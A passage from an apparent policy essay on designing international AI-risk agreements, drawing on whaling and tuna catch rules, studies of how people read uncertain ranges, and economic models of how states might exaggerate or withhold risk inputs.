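Treating disputed hypotheses as medium avoids a deadlock, but it also lets scientists keep a favored hypothesis from falling to low, or a rival one from rising to high, by refusing to agree. Grading the hypotheses before seeing the results should make this harder to do strategically, but people often already know what is at stake. In 2011, before the second round of trials, Pastene and Hatanaka predicted that the hypothesis with separate coastal and offshore O stocks would again push most of the catch offshore, and they used this prediction to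 argue that grading the hypotheses properly was essential.

That doesn't show that they or their opponents graded in bad faith. Japanese scientists consistently favored the hypotheses that suited coastal whaling, but the parent-offspring evidence later supported one of their main criticisms. The Japanese scientists also had more control over the evidence than their critics did. Of the 4,707 minke whales in Japan's genetic dataset, 58% came from its research hunts and the rest from accidental catches. Other scientists could analyze the data through the IWC but couldn't easily collect a comparable set.

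Deciding which variants pass also leaves room for judgment. In a 2019 review of Bryde's whales, a larger relative of the minke, the sub-committee tested five variants with each of two survey plans, making ten combinations. Only one combination was acceptable in all ten of the most demanding trials, which assumed that the whales reproduce slowly. Its median catch was 136 whales a year. Another combination allowed 165 but was borderline in six of those trials.

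The guidelines let the committee pass a variant with a "small number" of borderline results if they are close to acceptable. The sub-committee found that all the borderline results were close and passed all ten combinations. Counting six out of ten as a "small number" is generous, but the IWC published the result of each trial, so outsiders can see how much depended on this judgment.

The same incentives would apply to an agreement on AI. In the table of two imaginary states, expected damage was $20 million a year with State A's inputs and $10 billion with State B's. Suppose safeguards have to keep damage below $150 million under an input set with a high grade and below $1 billion under one with a medium grade. They would have to reduce State B's figure by a factor of 67 if its inputs had a high grade, or 10 if they had a medium grade. If the grade were low, State B's figure wouldn't count.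 State A passes both tests with no safeguards, so it could gain more from lowering State B's grade than from changing any of its own inputs.

The whale procedure also relies on later surveys to correct mistakes, but later evidence would offer little protection against an AI catastrophe that wasn't preceded by smaller ones.

### Adopted in 1994 but never used for commercial whaling

In *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), the IWC accepted the procedure and described it as the main scientific component of a wider scheme for managing commercial whaling. Governments never agreed on the rest of the scheme, and the moratorium stayed in force. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019), a chapter from Norway's Fridtjof Nansen Institute, argues that the commission had become dominated by conflict over values, which usually leaves scientific advice with little influence. Someone who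 thinks killing whales is wrong has no reason to accept a catch limit just because the stock can sustain it.

The IWC allows Indigenous subsistence hunts and does use tested catch rules for them. In 2019 the sub-committee found that a rule for minke whales off West Greenland also worked for the hunt off East Greenland. The commission had set objectives for protecting the whales and meeting the communities' needs, so scientists knew what the rule had to achieve. But governments disagreed about whether to allow any commercial catch.

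Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the IWC. It left on June 30, 2019, and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Japan's RMP Team calculated a limit of 180 minke whales a year using the IWC's formula but its own choice of inputs. The team wrote that some of the hypotheses the IWC considered were closer to speculation than to science. It based the limit on the hypothesis of two stocks, J and O, and emphasized that the IWC committee had graded this hypothesis as high. The committee had not yet graded the rival hypothesis of an extra coastal stock.

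Japan could therefore cite the IWC's high plausibility rating for its preferred input even after leaving the IWC. It could do so without accepting the rest of the procedure, which would also have tested its catch rule against any rival hypothesis that the committee found plausible. Japan also used the lenient 60% setting, as Norway does for its own minke whaling. In the IWC's trials, a variant that only matches the lenient setting is not acceptable.

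Japan did keep some outside scrutiny. After the IWC's scientists updated their trials in 2021, the Fisheries Agency of Japan published a revised limit of 167, based on the same stock hypothesis. The agency's *Report of a Panel Appointed to Review a Proposed Revision* found that this limit, with two restrictions on where whalers could hunt, was in line with the RMP.

### Tested rules that set tuna catches

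Tuna fisheries have had more success with the method. Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues (2010), in *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna*, recount that the countries fishing for that species struggled for almost a decade to agree on a total catch because they were uncertain about the state of the stock. In 2002 the countries started work on a rule that would adjust the catch as new data arrived. They adopted one in 2011 and have used tested rules to set catches since.

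The commission responsible for Atlantic bluefin tuna adopted its own tested rule in 2022. Eastern and western fish mix, which created a problem much like the one with minke whales. Scientists also disagreed about how quickly the fish mature and how many die naturally. The rule set annual limits of 40,570 tonnes in the east and 2,726 tonnes in the west for 2023 to 2025. The commission applied it again in 2025, and both limits rose for 2026 to 2028.

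Tuna-fishing countries had conflicting interests too, since each wanted a larger share of the catch. But they all expected fishing to continue and wanted enough fish left to catch in later years. A government that disliked one year's limit still had a reason to keep the rule, because without it the countries would go back to negotiating every limit. At the IWC, opponents of commercial whaling could get the limit they wanted, zero, by leaving the moratorium in place.

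## How readers use a range and how parties respond

A minister or journalist reading a table of AI risk results would have to decide which figures to believe without the agreed grading standards that the whaling scientists had. Psychologists have studied how people read ranges and conflicting estimates. States would also know how negotiators planned to use the figures, and economists have worked out when that knowledge leads people to exaggerate.

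### Which part of a range people believe

A range such as 2°C to 5°C doesn't show which values are most likely, so readers have to guess. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, found in two studies that people's guesses depend on their motives and worldviews. According to the 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people who accepted climate change tended to think the middle or upper values of a warming range were most likely, while doubters tended to think all the values were equally likely or the lower ones were more likely.

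Differences in numeracy and reasoning ability did not explain the effect, but the effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. Such a clarification would be hard to add to a table of results by party. A climate scientist can say that the middle of a range is more likely than the ends, but an operator who said the same about the range between two governments' results would be taking sides. Each government could still explain how likely it considers the values within its own range.

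The review also describes an older experiment in which Johnson and Slovic told people that a chemical in drinking water would most likely give cancer to 1 person in a million, but that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 10 in a million. About half of the respondents, who were not a representative sample, thought the highest figure was correct. Many users of RCP8.5 also mistook the top of a range for a forecast. If readers of AI results did the same, a state could raise the public's estimate of the risk by submitting a very high figure.

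### One wide range or two conflicting figures

Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, showed 130 students three versions of two experts' forecasts of sea-level rise. In one, both experts predicted 10 to 40 inches. In another, one expert predicted 10 inches and the other 40. In the third, a mix of the two, one predicted 10 to 25 inches and the other 25 to 40.

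The students' best guess averaged about 25 inches in every version. They were most confident when the experts agreed on the wide range, and least confident when each expert gave a different exact figure. They also rated the agreed range as the most credible and, when shown it, bid the least for insurance against a wrong guess. A second study, with 937 people, mostly from a national online panel, produced similar ratings but no significant difference in how much insurance people bought. Participants rated overlapping ranges similarly to full agreement, and non-overlapping ranges similarly to conflicting figures.

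States could therefore look more or less divided depending on how they report the same views. If one puts the risk at 2% and another at 0.2%, readers will see a conflict. If they instead report 0.5% to 8% and 0.05% to 0.8%, the ranges overlap, and readers may find both states more credible.

The studies also offer some evidence against the worry that publishing extreme figures makes them more credible. The students' own ranges of likely values averaged about 22 inches wide, compared with 30 for the experts' range, because the students trimmed both ends. However, Benjamin and Budescu gave the experts neutral labels such as "Scientist A". Readers who know which government supplied a figure may trust or reject it for that reason.

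Professionals may mind conflict between experts less than students do. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) asked 80 US insurance professionals what they would charge to cover homes against floods, hurricanes and fires. In one version, two risk-modeling firms both put the yearly chance of damage at 1%. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. In a third, one firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%.

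One-year premiums were on average 25% higher with the shared range and 30% higher with the conflicting figures than with the agreed 1%. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and insurers charged less for fire when the firms disagreed than when the firms shared a range. However, Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs*, found in two experiments that people treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently when some of the conflicting advisers express certainty.

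When the firms disagreed about fire, 44% of the insurers thought at least one firm had done its work badly, compared with 15% when both firms said 1%. For floods and hurricanes, disagreement made no significant difference to this judgment. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, so they may expect experts to agree about them. Readers who know how little data there is on AI catastrophes may instead regard disagreement as normal.

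People can also use a grade printed beside a forecast, which matters for plausibility ratings. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) had participants make decisions based on forecasts of overnight temperatures. Participants chose more cautiously when the forecaster expressed low confidence, and also when the forecast had a wider spread. But the forecasters in these experiments graded themselves, and a state that graded its own inputs would have a strong incentive to express high confidence.

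### How negotiators differ from other readers

In *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested the kind of people who would use such a table. Their 217 subjects were policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate talks, and more than half were active negotiators. The policymakers first estimated the chance that warming by 2100 would fall into each of four bands. They then saw climate models' projections for a particular emissions path and gave new estimates for that path.

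About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' figures almost exactly, while 18% didn't change any of their original estimates. Overall, the policymakers stayed closer to their first estimates than to the models' figures. A comparison group of 140 business students started with similar estimates but moved further toward the models' figures.

Active negotiators ended up further from the models than the other policymakers. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that the negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their country's position. Another possibility is that respondents didn't take the emissions path as given and let their doubts about it affect their answers.

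Some policymakers and students saw only the climate models' average and a box covering 90% of the results, while others also saw a dot for every model. The dots brought the policymakers' estimates closer to the models' results, except for warming above 4°C, but made no significant difference to the students' estimates. This modestly supports publishing every result instead of only a summary.

In the experiment, the first estimates for the four bands added up to 100% for only 18% of respondents, so a state whose inputs contradict each other may just have made a common mistake.

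It is uncertain whether findings from experiments on the public usually apply to officials. Joshua Kertzer compared experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found a significant difference in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this result survived many checks, but that few of the experiments had affected either group, so the experiments may have been too weak to reveal a difference. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, recommend including decision-makers in future tests because they may reach different conclusions.

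### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

The decision rule affects which figures states submit in the first place. Suppose A believes that the risk of a catastrophe is 2% and B believes it is 0.2%. (Unlike State A in the first table, A is the more worried party here.) The operator accepts results between 0.01% and 20%. The agreed figure is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two results, and each party wants it to match its own belief. If both are honest, the agreed figure is:

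*√(2% × 0.2%) ≈ 0.63%*

But if B is honest, A can get exactly the 2% it wants by stating 20%. B's best reply is to state 0.01%, which gives:

*√(20% × 0.01%) ≈ 0.45%*

Neither party can now do better, because both have reached the limits of what they can state. The result is closer to B's belief than it would have been if both had been honest, because B can state a figure 20 times lower than its belief, while A can state one only 10 times higher than its own.

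The agreed figure no longer depends on what the parties think. If new evidence halved A's estimate to 1%, A would still state 20% and the agreed figure would still be 0.45%. It does depend on the limits. With limits of 0.1% and 10%, for example, it would be 1%. The parties would therefore have good reason to fight over the limits.

An ordinary midpoint favors A. If B states 0.01%, A can state 3.99% and get a midpoint of 2%. B can't push the midpoint any lower, because 0.01% is the lowest value permitted.

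### Medians and worst cases

Now add C, which believes the risk is 0.7%, and use the median. If everyone is honest, the median is 0.7%. Raising A's figure to 20% doesn't change the median, because C's figure is still in the middle. Lowering A's figure below 0.7% would move the median further from A's belief. The same reasoning applies to B in the other direction, and C already has the outcome it wants.

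The economist Hervé Moulin analyzed such rules in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980). Under a median, no party can gain by misstating its favorite outcome, whatever the others state, as long as it likes outcomes less the further they are from that favorite. Moulin also showed that the median can include fixed figures. If A and B were the only parties, the result from a common reference set could replace C's figure, provided neither could influence it. The body that prepared the set would have limited power, because the median would always lie between A's figure and B's.

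Under a worst-case rule, the highest figure determines the outcome. A gets its 2% by reporting honestly, and neither B nor C can lower the outcome. So this rule also gives the parties no reason to exaggerate, as long as they want the outcome to match their beliefs. The last column of the table instead assumes that A wants the strictest possible limits and B wants the loosest.

| Rule | Parties | All are honest | Each wants its belief adopted | A wants the highest figure, B the lowest |
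|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | A, B | 1.1% | 2% | 10% |
| Geometric mean | A, B | 0.63% | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| Median | A, B, C | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Worst case | A, B, C | 2% | 2% | 20% |

The median gives the same outcome in all three cases, but it doesn't make every statement in the last column honest. It gives a party reason to state the outcome it wants rather than the risk it believes in. A state that wants light rules whatever the danger can still submit 0.01%, although the median stops that figure from moving the result.

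Using the median also limits the influence of sincere extreme estimates. If A alone found convincing evidence that the risk was 15%, the median would stay at 0.7% until A persuaded B or C. A worst-case rule would respond to A's estimate immediately, but it would do so even if A had made the estimate up. The whaling scientists' plausibility grades are one way to limit this problem.

The median also depends on which parties are in the talks. If two allies joined and copied A's 2%, the median would rise from 0.7% to 2%. Allied states, like near-identical climate models, can be given too much weight.

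The median also has to apply to the final results, not to each input separately. Suppose three states estimate the chance of an attack and its damage as follows:

| State | Chance | Damage | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | $10 million | $2 million |
| Q | 10% | $40 million | $4 million |
| R | 30% | $30 million | $9 million |

The median chance is 20% and the median damage is $30 million, for an expected damage of $6 million. If P lowers its stated chance to 10%, the median chance falls to 10% and the expected damage to $3 million, much closer to the $2 million that P's honest inputs give. The median of the three final results would have been $4 million, and P couldn't have lowered it.

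### When only permission matters

A state may care only about which side of the tolerable level the figure falls on. Suppose that level is 1%, A wants a ban, and B and C want permission. The averaging method would then settle the dispute. If the result is the arithmetic mean of A's and B's figures, A can guarantee a ban by stating its honest 2%. If it is the geometric mean, B can guarantee permission by stating 0.01%, because even 20% from A would bring the result to only 0.45%.

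Using the median amounts to a majority vote on whether the risk is above 1%. Two of the three parties are below 1%, so the result is permission. Party A has no reason to exaggerate, but no reason to be accurate either, since 1.5% and 15% have the same effect. Readers can learn from its figure that it wants a ban, but not how large it thinks the risk is.

Under a worst-case rule, any party can impose a ban by stating a figure above 1%. A state that believes the risk is 0.7%, but wants to hold back a rival's industry, could state 1.1%. Critics would find it very hard to show that such a small difference was dishonest.

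### Evidence that rivals can check

Parties can also supply evidence, and their rivalry may then help readers. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied this in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), using a model in which parties can conceal facts but can't falsify them.

Suppose two states know of eight studies on whether an AI system helps novices build a weapon. Three find a large effect and five find almost none. A state that wants light rules might publish only the five, but its rival would publish the other three. Readers would see all eight even if they hadn't known what to ask for.

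Readers can learn the facts from rival parties if the rivals all know them, readers can verify them, and at least one party always has a reason to correct a misleading picture. This may fail if one state holds most of the evidence, as Japan did with whale genetics. It may also fail if all the parties benefit from hiding the same fact. For example, states with large AI industries could all prefer to withhold their worst test results, even if they disagree about everything else.

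When only one party has the evidence, readers can still learn a lot by being suspicious. Suppose a government knows its country's leading system's danger score, from 1 to 5, and may publish or withhold it. A government with a score of 1 will publish it. Readers will then assume that a silent government has at least a 2, so one with a 2 also does better to publish. The same logic applies to 3 and 4, and eventually readers treat silence as a 5. But this works only if readers know that the score exists and assume the worst when they don't see it.

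### Figures that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) studies statements that a speaker can make without penalty and that nobody can verify, which economists call *cheap talk*. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, and readers initially consider every level equally likely. A government knows the true level but wants readers to act as if it were 10 points higher.

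If readers believed exact figures, the government would add 10 to each one. If readers subtracted 10 to compensate, the government would add 20, so exact figures can't remain credible. In this example, the government can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 30. Readers then assume the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high".

A government that knows the level is 30 wants readers to assume 40, which is 25 points from both responses, so it has no preference between the two words. Below 30 it prefers "low", and above 30 it prefers "high", so readers can believe it. If it wanted to shift readers' estimates by 25 points or more, they could learn nothing from its words. Parties' statements can be more informative when their interests conflict less.

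People are more honest than this theory predicts. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, paired 500 senders, who knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box, with 500 receivers who had to estimate it. Some senders earned more if the receiver's estimate was accurate, others if it was high, and others if it was low. Even when senders had an incentive to mislead, about three-quarters of the numbers they chose were skewed by no more than 3 percentage points in the direction that paid them.

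But many of these senders preferred to be vague. When the researchers paid for accuracy, senders chose words such as "probable" instead of a number only 14% of the time. An incentive to persuade raised that share by 25 percentage points. In another version, senders chose between a single number and a ten-point range, and the incentive made them 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range. A sender who knows the chance is 57% can truthfully say "between 55 and 65 percent" and still push the receiver's guess upward.

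Senders' incentives to persuade shifted receivers' guesses by about 15 percentage points, and 79% of this shift remained when receivers knew what the sender stood to gain. In a second study, academics described research findings to government policymakers. When the academics had an incentive to make an effect look large, the policymakers' estimates of it were 22% higher.

These results complicate Benjamin and Budescu's finding that readers prefer ranges. A range may honestly express uncertainty, but people who want to persuade also find it useful. A government that has to give a single best estimate as well as its range is less able to imply something it wouldn't say outright. Still, reluctance to lie may restrain governments less than it restrained Thaler's senders, because a government can choose an expert who sincerely believes a convenient figure.

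### Choosing one side's whole offer

Arbitrators in pay disputes have a similar problem. If they tend to split the difference, the union has a reason to ask for too much and the employer to offer too little. In 1966 the economist Carl Stevens proposed *final-offer arbitration*, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's offer without changing it. Major League Baseball has used the method for salary disputes since the 1970s.

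Suppose A believes the risk is 2% and B believes it is 0.2%. Each submits a figure to an arbitrator who privately believes the risk is 0.7% and will choose whichever figure is closer as a ratio. If A submits 20% and B submits 0.2%, B wins, because 20% is about 29 times the arbitrator's figure, while the arbitrator's figure is only 3.5 times B's. A would beat 0.2% by submitting 2%, but B could then win with 0.3%, and A could answer with 1.5%. If both knew the arbitrator's view, they would end up at 0.7%.

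The parties usually won't know the arbitrator's view. Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill showed in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (1983) that their offers can then stay far apart. If each side only wants the most favorable result and the arbitrator's view follows a normal distribution, the offers are about 2.5 standard deviations apart. On a ratio scale, if one standard deviation is a factor of three, the two stated risks would differ by a factor of about 16. That is wider than the tenfold gap between A's and B's beliefs, but far narrower than the 2,000-fold gap between the limits.

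The evidence from pay disputes is mixed. Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom studied police pay in New Jersey in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (1984). Unions won most of the final-offer cases, apparently because their offers were more moderate than the employers'. Final-offer arbitration may therefore have moderated unions more than employers. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1992), Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues found that it led to at least as many disputes as ordinary arbitration in laboratory bargaining. Even if it makes offers more reasonable, it doesn't necessarily help the parties settle.

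For AI, the arbitrator would choose between whole input sets, so a state could have its entire set rejected because of one indefensible input. That would discourage the most obvious exaggerations. But the arbitrator needs an independent view of the risk to choose, and governments that can't agree on a common reference set may not trust anyone to be independent.

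## What a table of AI risk results by party would look like

An arbitrator could judge the parties' figures more easily if independent estimates already existed. Several international bodies now assess AI risks, and in December 2025 researchers published detailed numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. A table by party could use the same structure as those models, although the researchers warn against relying on the exact numbers.

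### International reports on AI's risks and future

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and governments nominate members of its advisory panel. The writers have full discretion over the content, so their findings aren't any government's stated position. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, while governments that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to a short summary by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also titled *International AI safety report 2026*.

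Its scenarios for 2030 draw on work by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), the OECD considers four outcomes plausible: AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. AI in 2030 could be about as capable as it is today or far more capable. A government that expects a plateau and one that expects rapid progress can both cite this range, and readers can't tell from the word "plausible" how much weight either view deserves.

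In 2024 an international network of government AI safety institutes agreed that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible. The following year the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Either body might help run a table of results by party. But the panel's members serve in a personal capacity and can't state their governments' inputs, so governments would still have to submit their own.

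*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters of how large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could affect the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if LLMs gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

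If such an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the increase would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year. A table would have to list these deaths separately from economic damage. Otherwise each government would need to put a dollar value on a life, and the parties would have one more input to dispute.

### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

The cyberattack formula used earlier multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success and the damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state. The paper splits each attack into steps using a public catalog of hackers' methods, and estimates the chance that each step succeeds, assuming the previous one did.

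To estimate how much AI helps attackers, the researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty, chose five, and asked experts how each input would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task. An expert might say that attackers break into a network 20% of the time without AI, 25% with a system that solves an easy task and 40% with one that solves a hard task. A new system's test results determine which of these estimates goes into the model.

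Collecting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, the model had ten inputs and five levels of AI capability, so a full set meant 50 estimates from each expert. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and gave a second round of estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an LLM to simulate five cybersecurity experts.

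The researchers ran the model many times on random draws from the experts' ranges. They took all the inputs in each run from the same expert, which avoided combinations that no expert believed. Whoever runs the model for a table by party could likewise draw all the inputs in each run from one party's set.

### What the cyberattack models found

Estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing. No single input drove the increases across scenarios. The researchers found this using logarithms, the same method used earlier to divide up the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters'.

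Estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for attacks without AI, which lowered the average by leaving out rare, very high values. A government could lower its own result by narrowing its ranges in this way, without changing its best guess.

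For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the researchers could compare human experts with experts simulated by an LLM. The LLM's probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. After the risk model combined each group's estimates, the results for how much AI increases total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

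The human experts also disagreed with one another more about quantities than about probabilities. One likely reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%. A state that inflates a 20% chance of success can multiply its result by at most five, but the formula doesn't limit how many attackers it can claim.

Comparing the LLM with people doesn't show which is right. Jackson and colleagues note that groups of human experts also disagree with each other on these questions, and that there is no record of outcomes to calibrate them against. In one comparison in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a panel of simulated experts was closer to a human panel than two human panels were to each other. That result is encouraging for anyone who wants cheap estimates, but both kinds of panel could be wrong. Jackson and colleagues also worry about using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI, and expect policymakers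 to trust the results less than human judgment.

In a comment on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a member of the modeling team writes that the main limitation is probably the reliance on only two cybersecurity benchmarks. Some experts told the team that the benchmark task they were given had little to do with the attack step they had to estimate.

The models also assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards. The researchers suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the chance that attackers succeed. In a treaty, this chance would be a fifth input to dispute, and a state that put it at 10% would get a result one-tenth as large.

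### A verdict that depends on one input

Suppose States A and B agree on the original four-input formula and on a tolerable level of $500 million a year. All figures in the table are invented.

| Input | State A | Common reference set | State B | A's result with B's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 200 | 400 | $400 million |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 10 | 10 | $100 million |
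| Chance of success | 1% | 5% | 10% | $1 billion |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $10 million | $25 million | $250 million |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$100 million** | **$1 billion** | **$10 billion** | |

State A finds the risk tolerable, but the risk exceeds the agreed level under the other two sets. If the operator swaps B's figures into A's set one at a time, only the chance of success reverses A's verdict. The operator can also calculate the value at which this happens:

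*$500 million ÷ (100 × 10 × $10 million) = 5%*

If A is right about everything else, A and B therefore only need to settle whether the chance of success is above 5%, not whether it is 1% or 10%. The reference set's figure is exactly 5%, so even a slightly higher estimate would reverse A's verdict.

Single swaps can miss reversals. If A is right that only 1% of attempts succeed, but B is right about both attackers and damage, the result is still $1 billion. Choosing either A's or B's figure for each of the three disputed inputs gives eight combinations, and the risk is tolerable in only three. A's verdict holds only if A is right about the chance of success and at least one of the other two inputs. A published table should therefore include swaps of two or more inputs where they change a verdict.

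Whether swapping a single input reverses the verdict also depends on the tolerable level. At $300 million, switching to B's figure for attackers would reverse A's verdict, but at $1.5 billion no single swap would. A state could argue for a level that makes its weakest input seem unimportant, so the operator should publish the value at which each input reverses the verdict, as well as whether each swap does.

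State A could also get a low result from an honest best guess. Suppose its experts think 1% is the most likely chance of success but see a 20% chance that the true figure is 25%. The average is then:

*80% × 1% + 20% × 25% = 5.8%*

With that average, A's expected damage is $580 million, above the tolerable level. The cyberattack researchers warn that experts tend to report the most likely value, and that combining such values directly is statistically unsound. Parties should therefore submit ranges with probabilities attached, and the operator should calculate the averages.

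Even a correct average doesn't show whether the damage comes from frequent small attacks or a rare catastrophe. Fifty attacks a year that each cost $10 million have the same expected damage as a 1-in-2,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Governments concerned about disasters would want another row in the table, such as the yearly chance that damage exceeds $100 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when rare events cause much of the damage, and they recommend modeling extreme outcomes separately.

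### Who submits inputs, and with what reasons

The simplest rule would allow each government in the talks to submit one set of inputs, so other governments would know whom to question about a figure. A state could get around the limit by asking allies to submit copies. The operator could print identical sets as one column with several names, but the allies could avoid that by changing a few figures slightly. A state might also have a friendly institute publish its preferred numbers as independent research.

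Many governments would struggle to find enough experts, since even the cyberattack researchers recruited only nine. A panel of simulated experts would let smaller states take part more cheaply. But a state could rerun the panel with different instructions until it got the figures it wanted. The operator could ask for the instructions and results of every run, though it might not be able to tell whether a state had left some out. If the operator helps a state prepare its inputs, someone else should check them. Jackson and colleagues report a similar concern about organizations that advise AI developers and later audit them.

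Written reasons for each input would help critics find mistakes. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes how this worked for nuclear power. A large US government study of reactor accidents drew intense criticism when it came out in 1975, and the nuclear regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But because the study's assumptions were explicit, reviewers could criticize particular data and modeling choices. In the cyberattack models, reasons also helped the researchers work out why estimated risk had fallen in two scenarios.

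A state can choose a number first and write a respectable reason afterward, or give a reason too vague to check, such as "expert judgment". The operator could ask each party what evidence would change its figure, and by how much. A state that named none would be admitting that it didn't expect any evidence to change its mind, and critics could quote the admission.

### Forecasts and sealed inputs

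Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make a risk model easier to test. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage doesn't rise, that is strong evidence against the model, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute. Whoever compiles the table could therefore require each party to submit dated forecasts that follow from its inputs.

A state with high figures could still dismiss a low count of attacks by saying that most go undetected, so it should have to state the detection rate in advance. In the example, B's inputs imply 400 successful attacks a year. If B had said that investigators detect 50% of them, it would have predicted 200 confirmed attacks, and a count of 20 would be strong evidence against its inputs.

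A state could still forecast common attacks honestly but choose an estimate of the damage from a rare disaster that helps its negotiating position, because a year of data would be unlikely to test that estimate. It could also influence the score if its own agencies decide which attacks to confirm. An independent count would help, but victims often keep attacks secret.

Parties could submit sealed inputs, and the operator could open them all at once. This would prevent B from raising its figures after seeing how low A's were, but A could still calculate its own result beforehand by multiplying its four inputs. That calculation would be less useful if the parties submitted their inputs before agreeing on the tolerable level, though a state may guess roughly what that level will be.

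Parties also need a way to correct mistakes. In the ransomware study, one expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for attacks without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value. A rule against all changes would preserve such errors, but if corrections were allowed, a state could use one to submit a strategic figure late. The operator could print the original and revised figures together, with the reason for the change.

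### Secret inputs

Besides helping attackers, detailed inputs could reveal what a government's spies know about its rivals. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested that sharing a risk model's structure may often be more useful than sharing its exact values, which can be more sensitive. But in a table by party, the values are what the governments disagree about.

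Hiding a single value doesn't work if the operator publishes everything else. Suppose A keeps its chance of success secret. Readers can still recover it from the result and the other three inputs:

*$100 million ÷ (100 × 10 × $10 million) = 1%*

The operator would also have to withhold another figure or round the result heavily. Alternatively, it could have a trusted examiner read the secret input and the evidence for it, then publish only whether the evidence supports a figure above or below 5%. Readers would learn what they need about A's verdict without the exact figure.

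A state could abuse this protection by classifying whichever input it finds hardest to defend. Swapping inputs one at a time and in combination would show whether the secret input matters, and the parties could agree that any input that can reverse a verdict must go to the examiner. But the state would still decide which documents the examiner sees.

Governments and companies may also withhold information because they fear lawsuits or embarrassment. The workshop participants suggested legal protection for those who report risks in good faith. They also wanted a trusted body outside government and industry to collect reports, and pointed to NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems. Legal protection would encourage openness, though a company might report a problem mainly to avoid liability for it.

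### Inputs that expire

Inputs about AI capabilities go out of date quickly. When the cyberattack researchers ran their simulations in October 2025, they set the best AI performance at 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. A government still using the estimates that go with those scores a year later would be describing older systems.

Forecasts of progress can become outdated just as fast. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins writes in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the complexity of tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every seven months. If a state used that figure as an input and the doubling time then fell to four months, the state would expect an 11-fold increase over two years, but the actual increase would be 64-fold.

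Each input could therefore carry a date or an event after which it expires. Workshop participants generally preferred to update inputs when the evidence changed, such as after the release of a much more capable system or a new kind of attack, rather than only on fixed dates. Modelers would record the evidence and assumptions behind each input so they could tell which inputs a new development had undermined.

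A state that benefits from an old figure could deny that the event has happened, or delay the tests that would prove it. A fixed deadline would limit the delay. If the state hadn't updated its input by then, the operator could replace it with the one from the common reference set. In the example, this would raise A's chance of success from 1% to 5% and bring its result up to the tolerable level. The same rule would halve B's result if B's figure expired. But a state that preferred the reference figure could let its own expire and avoid having to defend either one.
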